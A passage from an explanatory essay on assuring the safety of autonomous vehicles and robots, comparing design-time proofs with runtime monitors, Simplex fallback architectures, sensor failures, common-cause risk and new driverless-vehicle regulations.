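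This catches a danger that the design check can't, because nobody knows in advance where the pedestrians will be. But it predicts risk from what the perception system reports, without testing whether the report is true. If the camera and lidar miss a pedestrian, the agent builds no model of that person and calculates no risk. If the pedestrian's reported position freezes at 8 metres, each new calculation starts from the same wrong distance. Al-Nuaimi and colleagues also acknowledge that their probabilities may not match how people behave.

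The car also has fixed safety zones. It slows from 5 to 2 miles per hour if a moving object comes within 6 metres of its front or 2 metres of any other side, and stops if the object comes within 3 metres of the front or 1 metre elsewhere. These rules don't depend on the calculated probabilities, so they still work if the model of the pedestrian's behaviour is wrong. But they use the same sensors, so they don't help if the car fails to detect a pedestrian.

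### What the system does after an alarm

The delivery robot stops, the simulated aeroplane returns to its launch point and the cruise control might hand over to the driver. Each of these fallbacks also depends on certain conditions. A handover requires an attentive person, which Uber's test car did not have in Tempe. A safe stop requires a safe place, and a lander descending towards Mars has none. Even in a car park, a stopped car and a pedestrian can each wait for the other to move, so Al-Nuaimi and colleagues' car plays a message telling people they may go first.

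A fallback also has to begin while the danger can still be avoided. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a rule that cars stay at least one foot apart. By the time a monitor detects that the gap is less than a foot, the crash may be inevitable. An ordinary program can often stop and report an error, but a car can't go back and brake earlier.

One theorem shows that a fallback preserves safety if the monitor detects an unsafe command before it reaches the motors or brakes. The system can then discard the command and use a safe one. But the monitor can detect that the physical world has departed from the model only after the departure has happened. In that case, the theorem shows only that the fallback would have kept the modelled system safe if it had started when the departure began.

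### Simplex

Many designs use an arrangement called Simplex for the fallback. It combines a complex controller that performs well but may be impossible to verify with a simpler one that performs less well but can be proved to keep the system safe. A decision module chooses between them based on the system's state. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes the module as also using the action that the complex controller proposes. Engineers verify the simpler controller and the decision module statically, and the module checks at run time which controller to use.

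The complex controller could be a neural network or a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre where the aircraft rolls, then pulls up. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds on Simplex and describes it as separating a controller's capability from its authority to affect the physical system.

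The decision module has to identify the states from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states recoverable. If the simple controller takes over in a recoverable state, every later state is recoverable too. A state can be safe but not recoverable, as when a car has not yet hit a wall but is moving too fast to stop in time.

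Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stopped lorry. Its simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, and its decision module checks the gap ten times a second. Braking from 30 metres per second takes 90 metres. But if the module leaves the complex controller in charge until the next check, the car travels another 3 metres and may speed up. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches 30.2 metres per second and then needs 91.2 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch to the simple controller while the gap is still just over 94 metres. If the distance reading can be wrong by 4 metres, the module has to switch at a reading of just over 98 metres.

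Like the earlier margins for sensor error, this one works only while the error stays within its limit, and it sometimes makes the car brake sooner than necessary.

Researchers have adapted Simplex to systems that are hard to verify as a whole. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) divides the proof among components, each with its own assumptions and guarantees, and uses switching to maintain the guarantees. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check what the fallback controller proposes during operation instead of verifying the controller in advance. They prove that this prevents collisions in a group of F-16 aircraft flown by neural networks, even though the networks occasionally give unsafe commands.

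Simplex was designed for faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex's guarantee requires the simple controller and the decision module to run in every cycle, so the guarantee can fail if the operating system they run on crashes.

A shared sensor can defeat this design too. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version in which both controllers receive the sensor data. If the decision module also uses the frozen distance reading in the lorry example, it calculates that the car has plenty of room and leaves the complex controller in charge. The simple controller could have stopped the car without knowing the distance, by braking as hard as it can, but the decision to let it do so depends on the failed sensor.

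## Whether running both checks gives extra assurance

Researchers who combine static and dynamic checks differ in how much assurance they claim. Ferrando and colleagues say their method provides "at least some guarantee of the validity of our results". Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) go further in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI*, a report by a European network of runtime-verification researchers. They say a monitor that checks a proof's assumptions during operation "completes the overall verification".

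The most ambitious claim is that the system is safe whether or not the proof's assumptions hold. It follows from three premises:

- Coverage: if the assumptions hold throughout a run, the system is safe in that run.
- Detection: if an assumption fails, the monitor reports it while there is still time to act.
- Fallback: if the monitor reports a problem in time, the fallback keeps the system safe, even without the sensor that failed.

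Every run either meets the assumptions or breaks one, so if all three premises are true, every run is safe. This argument is valid, but its premises still need to be examined.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

If the list of assumptions is complete, the coverage premise is hard to dispute, because a correct proof shows it. But engineers can only write monitors for assumptions they know about.

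Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, studied which assumptions researchers state. They describe the role of an assumption with the formula

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here Ĝ is a guarantee proved for a model m and the data x behind it, and G is the corresponding guarantee for the real system w in its environment e. The assumption A connects the two guarantees, and u stands for m, x, w and e together. If A is false, Ĝ is still a correct theorem, but it does not support G.

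They collected 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and runtime assurance of computer-controlled physical systems. In each, they looked for assumptions, meaning conditions that a guarantee depended on, often signalled by phrases such as "given" or "provided that". They labelled each assumption by subject and left out statements too vague to be false, such as that the environment behaves reasonably. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. An assumption could have several labels, and there were 637 labels in all.

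More than half of the labels (53.8%) concerned modelling, such as how a paper simplified the system. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting performance. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption that sensing is accurate.

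The 8.5% figure may be too low. People assigned the labels by hand, and Li and colleagues warn that their broadest label, "abstraction", may include some assumptions about sensing. Their search probably also favoured papers about modelling. A company may document its sensor assumptions even if researchers omit them from a paper to save space, so the study is better evidence about published proofs than about cars on the road.

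One of the surveyed papers shows the value of an explicit assumption. Its proof requires that no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. If the limit is two in ten, a monitor can count missing readings and raise an alarm if a third goes missing within ten. The monitor would not detect false readings, so those need a separate assumption.

Defenders of the coverage premise can reply that a monitor does not need a complete list. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2021) describes how to generate monitors from a model of the system as well as a specification, so the monitor can report any input the model does not allow. This catches departures nobody listed, but only if they affect something the model includes.

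### Alarms that come too late

Suppose the cruise control assumes that the brakes can slow the car by at least 5 metres per second squared, but the road is icy. The first sign may come when the car brakes for a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead and slows by only 2 metres per second squared. At 30 metres per second, the car now needs 225 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time even if the monitor detects the broken assumption at once.

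In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) stress that a monitor has to detect a violation early enough for the fallback to help, which requires analysing how the physical system moves. On a dry road, the same car needs 90 metres to stop, and its reaction allowance is 10 metres, which it covers in a third of a second. If its distance sensor freezes when the lorry is 100 metres away, an alarm after 0.3 seconds leaves 91 metres, which is just enough, but an alarm after one second leaves only 70 metres.

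A late alarm is still useful because an alarm with 70 metres left would cut the speed at which the car hits the lorry from 30 metres per second to about 14. Engineers can also allow for a known detection time by lengthening the required gap. For a one-second delay, the allowance would have to grow from 10 metres to 30. To handle ice, the car could estimate the road's grip before it needs to brake hard.

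These remedies work when engineers can put a limit on the detection time. They can't do so when no available sensor can distinguish a false reading from a true one, as in the earlier example of the frozen "safe" signal.

An alarm must also reach a person or system that will act on it. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why the crew had no earlier warning. The aircraft had two fuel computers and used whichever was rated healthier. That computer gave correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its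 low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

### Broken assumptions that do no harm

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a broken assumption is not necessarily dangerous. A proof covers only runs in which its assumptions hold, so a run that violates them may still be safe.

In the paper's experiment, for example, the monitor would report a violation if a driver accelerated when it was unsafe, but the original agent's property would still hold, because its proof had also succeeded with all sixteen inputs allowed. Only the altered agent depended on the assumption.

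Needless alarms matter because each one may trigger the fallback. Littlewood and Rushby include both kinds of error in a formula for risk. In simplified form, it is

risk per hour = d × m × c₁ + F × c₂

where d is the number of real hazards per hour, m the fraction that the system misses, and c₁ the cost of missing one. F is the number of needless fallbacks per hour and c₂ the cost of each. The rarity of real hazards reduces only the first term.

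Suppose a monitor prevents one crash in 100,000 hours but stops the car needlessly every 1,000 hours. That makes 100 needless stops for each crash prevented. If one stop in 200 causes an equally serious crash, the stops cause half a crash for each one the monitor prevents, and the monitor is worth having. If one stop in 50 causes such a crash, the stops cause two, and the car would be safer without the monitor.

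Developers can reduce this problem by repeating the proof without each assumption in turn and monitoring only the assumptions the proof needs. This is not always possible. The model checker for the Mars rover, for example, ran out of memory when its inputs were unrestricted. Developers can also match the response to the violation. During testing, a needless alarm only takes time to investigate. On the road, a car could record that someone has pressed both pedals and reserve its emergency stop for a sensor that has stopped sending data.

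### Fallbacks that need sensors

A fallback also needs information. A car can brake in its lane without a camera, but to pull over it needs data showing that the next lane and the verge are clear. If the failed sensor supplied that data, the car may have to stop where it is, which can be dangerous on a motorway. Sifakis and Harel call human supervision of a car on autopilot "a very risky idea", because a person who takes over needs enough information and time to understand the situation.

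The best reply is that designers can choose where the vehicle operates, for example by keeping a driverless shuttle on slow roads where it can stop almost anywhere. Sifakis and Harel note that restricting the area also makes the surroundings more predictable and lets engineers install extra sensing equipment along the route. On faster roads, a car could store a recently calculated path to the verge and follow it for a few seconds if its camera fails. This works only if the monitor detects the failure promptly, because a path calculated after the failure may be wrong.

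None of the three premises is true without exception, so the conclusion that every run is safe does not follow. The combination can still reduce the danger. Ignoring false alarms, the probability of an unsafe journey is at most the sum of three probabilities:

- an assumption that nobody listed fails;
- a listed assumption fails and the alarm is missing or late;
- the alarm comes in time but the fallback fails.

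Suppose listed assumptions fail on 100 of every 100,000 journeys and unlisted ones on one. If the monitor catches 95% of the listed failures in time and the fallback then works 98% of the time, at most about eight journeys in 100,000 are unsafe: 1 from unlisted failures, 5 from listed failures the monitor misses, and 1.9 from listed failures it catches but the fallback doesn't handle safely. Without a monitor and fallback, the limit would be 101. But if all the listed failures are faults in a sensor the monitor also relies on, it may catch none of them, and the limit would again be 101.

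### Do two different checks corroborate each other?

A more modest argument is that a system deserves more confidence if it passes two different kinds of check instead of one. Ahrendt and colleagues recommend monitoring safety-critical systems even for properties that developers have already proved, as "a double check that everything goes well".

Ahrendt and colleagues argue for monitoring a system even after verifying it, because a proof often covers a model of the system, while the monitor observes the actual program on its actual processor. A monitor on separate hardware could, for example, detect a faulty processor that makes the car accelerate against the agent's rules. They also write that if a model checker has settled the question for every run, "the need for runtime verification vanishes". If the proof applies to the running system, the monitor can raise only false alarms.

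How much running both checks helps depends on the property being checked. A frozen "safe" signal satisfies the cruise control's main property, so a monitor for that property would report nothing before the crash. Littlewood and Rushby expect little benefit from monitoring a component's detailed requirements, because critical software usually meets them and the mistakes are often in the requirements. They recommend monitoring claims about the safety of the whole system. For the A340, such a claim might limit how unevenly the fuel can be distributed among the tanks. For the car, the claim could be that the gap is long enough, as measured by a separate sensor.

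A lack of reports from a monitor is evidence that violations are rare only if the monitor would have reported them. If violations happened at random once every 1,000 hours on average, the chance of none in 3,000 hours would be about 5%. So 3,000 hours without a report from such a monitor is good reason to think violations are rarer than that.

Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, ask whether combining different arguments can strengthen a safety claim, as combining different components can make a machine more reliable. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed a case that combines a proof with statistical testing, as a British defence standard had suggested. In one plausible example, adding the second argument reduced the remaining doubt to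 a third of what it had been. But they found that a second argument can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable.

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 systems are safe. One specification in ten is so lax that it accepts any behaviour. The testers use the same specification as the proof to decide whether a test has passed, so a lax one lets unsafe systems pass both checks. With a sound specification, the tests miss one unsafe system in ten. The proof never accepts an unsafe system, but it succeeds for only one safe system in five.

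| | All systems | Pass the tests | Pass the tests and the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, sound specification | 810 | 810 | 162 |
| Safe, lax specification | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Unsafe, sound specification | 90 | 9 | 0 |
| Unsafe, lax specification | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share that is unsafe | 10% | 2.1% | 3.8% |

The proof removes the nine unsafe systems that the tests missed. But it also fails for most of the safe systems with sound specifications, so a successful proof is partly a sign that the specification was lax. If the proof succeeded for four in five of those safe systems, the unsafe share would fall to 1.3%, and the proof would add confidence. Littlewood and Wright take no position on how often the harmful case arises in practice.

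### When two safeguards share a cause

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1% of hazards. If their misses are independent, the second misses 1% of the hazards that the first misses, so both miss 100 in every million hazards.

Suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause, such as fog that blinds two cameras. In a million hazards, both miss the same 1,000 because of that cause. Each also misses 9,000 others separately, and these overlap by chance in about 81 cases. Together they miss 1,081 in a million, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the rate if their misses were independent.

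Improving one safeguard on its own barely helps. Eliminating nine-tenths of its separate misses would reduce the total only from 1,081 to 1,008, while halving the shared misses would reduce it to 581.

Shared causes don't have to be shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby report that experiments with separately developed programs have repeatedly shown that engineers cannot assume the programs fail independently. One explanation is that some situations are harder than others for every program. The probability that both fail is then

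p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where p_A and p_B are the average failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the rates in a particular situation. The covariance is positive if the two tend to be high in the same situations, such as when a pedestrian wears dark clothes at night.

The method of Ferrando and colleagues generates both the environment model and the monitor from one description. This keeps the two consistent, but anything the description omits, such as the actual distance to the car ahead, is missing from both, so both checks can fail for the same reason.

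A monitor adds the most assurance when it uses information that the system it checks does not. Sifakis and Harel mention a report that a car's autopilot mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, an error much like the one at Thule. A second program examining the same image might make the same mistake. A monitor that used a map of traffic lights instead would avoid it, although the map could be out of date.

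### Why a proof has no miss rate

The calculation with two 1% miss rates does not apply well to a proof. A monitor may catch one hazard and miss the next, so engineers can estimate how often it fails. A correct proof rules out every violation of the property while its assumptions hold, but may rule out none when they do not.

*Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) connects proofs with failure rates through an idea of Littlewood's, the probability that a program is perfect. "Perfect" here means that the program will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. A 1% probability of imperfection means a 1% chance that the program would ever fail in such a way, not that it fails in 1% of cases.

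Littlewood and Rushby apply this to a system with two channels, either of which can make it safe. They based the system on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, whose main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code and whose backup was simple enough that someone might plausibly claim it had no design faults. Suppose the complex channel A fails on one demand in 1,000, and the simple channel B has a 1% probability of being imperfect.

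1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.
3. Whether B is perfect was settled before this demand arose, so A's failure on this demand gives no information about it.
4. The probability of system failure is therefore at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.

Step 3 would not work with two ordinary channels, because A's failure would suggest a difficult situation in which B is also more likely to fail.

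A proof can raise the probability that B is perfect but can't make it certain, because the specification may be wrong. An assessor's doubts about the channels may also be connected. Someone who sees A fail in a test may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements for B as well. The independence result does not remove this difficulty, and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to it in a later paper on two-channel systems.

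Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for shared causes, which makes the limit about C + P_A × P_B. They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value of C for a well-designed system, which doubles the limit in the example to 0.00002. They list shared sensors among the possible shared causes, and they leave hardware failures out of the main calculation. If both channels of a car relied on a distance sensor that gave a false "safe" in one dangerous situation in 1,000, C would be at least 0.001. The limit would then be about 0.00101, and even a perfect channel B would reduce it only to 0.001.

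### Design, operation or a mixture

Researchers disagree about where to put most of the effort. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, emphasises design and recommends writing high-level decisions as explicit rules that people can inspect and verify, while keeping learned components to tasks such as recognising images. Physical tests of an early prototype can endanger the testers, which is another reason to find errors beforehand. Luckcuck also counts monitoring as a useful formal method, because models made during design differ from the real world.

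Sifakis and Harel put more weight on operation. Traditional safety engineering tries to list every hazard and prepare a defence against each, and one analysis they cite found 176 types of hazard for automated vehicles. They also point out that a system can be faulty even when its parts have been verified. For example, four cars that reach a four-way stop together could each obey the right-of-way rule and wait forever. They conclude that formal verification of a whole autonomous system is not feasible and that only simulation and testing can assess it.

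The two positions overlap. Sifakis and Harel want a trusted monitor and fallback to protect the system from its less reliable parts, and they say engineers must develop both from models and validate them. Runtime assurance therefore still needs proof, but of smaller programs. Sifakis and Harel also support verifying the conventional parts of a system on the assumption that its learned parts are correct, which is close to what Dennis and colleagues do.

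Other researchers want to combine several kinds of evidence. Alves, Chance and Eder (2022) propose combining formal verification with simulation-based testing for driverless cars. Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems*, combine both with runtime verification.

Some evidence suggests that even crude simulations are useful. Luckcuck cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs that occurred during a robot's field test. However, the researchers already knew which bugs to look for, so the result does not show how many the simulation would have revealed without that knowledge. Sifakis and Harel warn against judging a car by its simulated mileage, because some miles test it much harder than others.

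For sensor errors, the strongest argument is for combining different methods. A proof and a simulation may share a wrong assumption about how fog affects a camera, and tests with a real camera in real fog can expose it. Those tests cover few situations, while a model checker can try every combination of inputs to the decision-making program.

### What safety rules require

Aviation rules address shared causes directly. As Littlewood and Rushby described them in 2012, the rules allow no single failure to cause a catastrophe, and they limit the probability of each potentially catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. This limit is based on a fleet's total flying time. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If there are 100 possible catastrophic failures and none should occur in that time, each must occur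 less than once in a billion hours.

Certification specialists doubted that careful development alone could justify such confidence in software, and suggested adding different or simpler backups. But the ban on single failures applies only to failures engineers have classified as catastrophic. Boeing classified unwanted MCAS activation as "major", and a single sensor could trigger it.

Two international standards for road vehicles make roughly the same distinction between faults and misinterpretation. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electronic systems that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that cannot see through glare.

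On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. They must also have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, and show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible (UN News, 2026).

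According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a companion proposal calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, as well as monitoring once vehicles are in use. Draft guidance for both sets of rules covers how a system performs in normal, critical and failure situations, and which events manufacturers must report, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of its contents. This approach is closer to combining different kinds of evidence than to relying on proof or monitoring alone.

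Manufacturers' monitoring under these rules can turn a report about one vehicle into a correction for thousands of others, but it is too slow to replace a monitor inside a car that has a third of a second to start braking. If the monitor inside the car recorded every broken assumption, as Ferrando and colleagues' monitor did in simulation, the manufacturer could find a weakness in the proof before it caused a crash.
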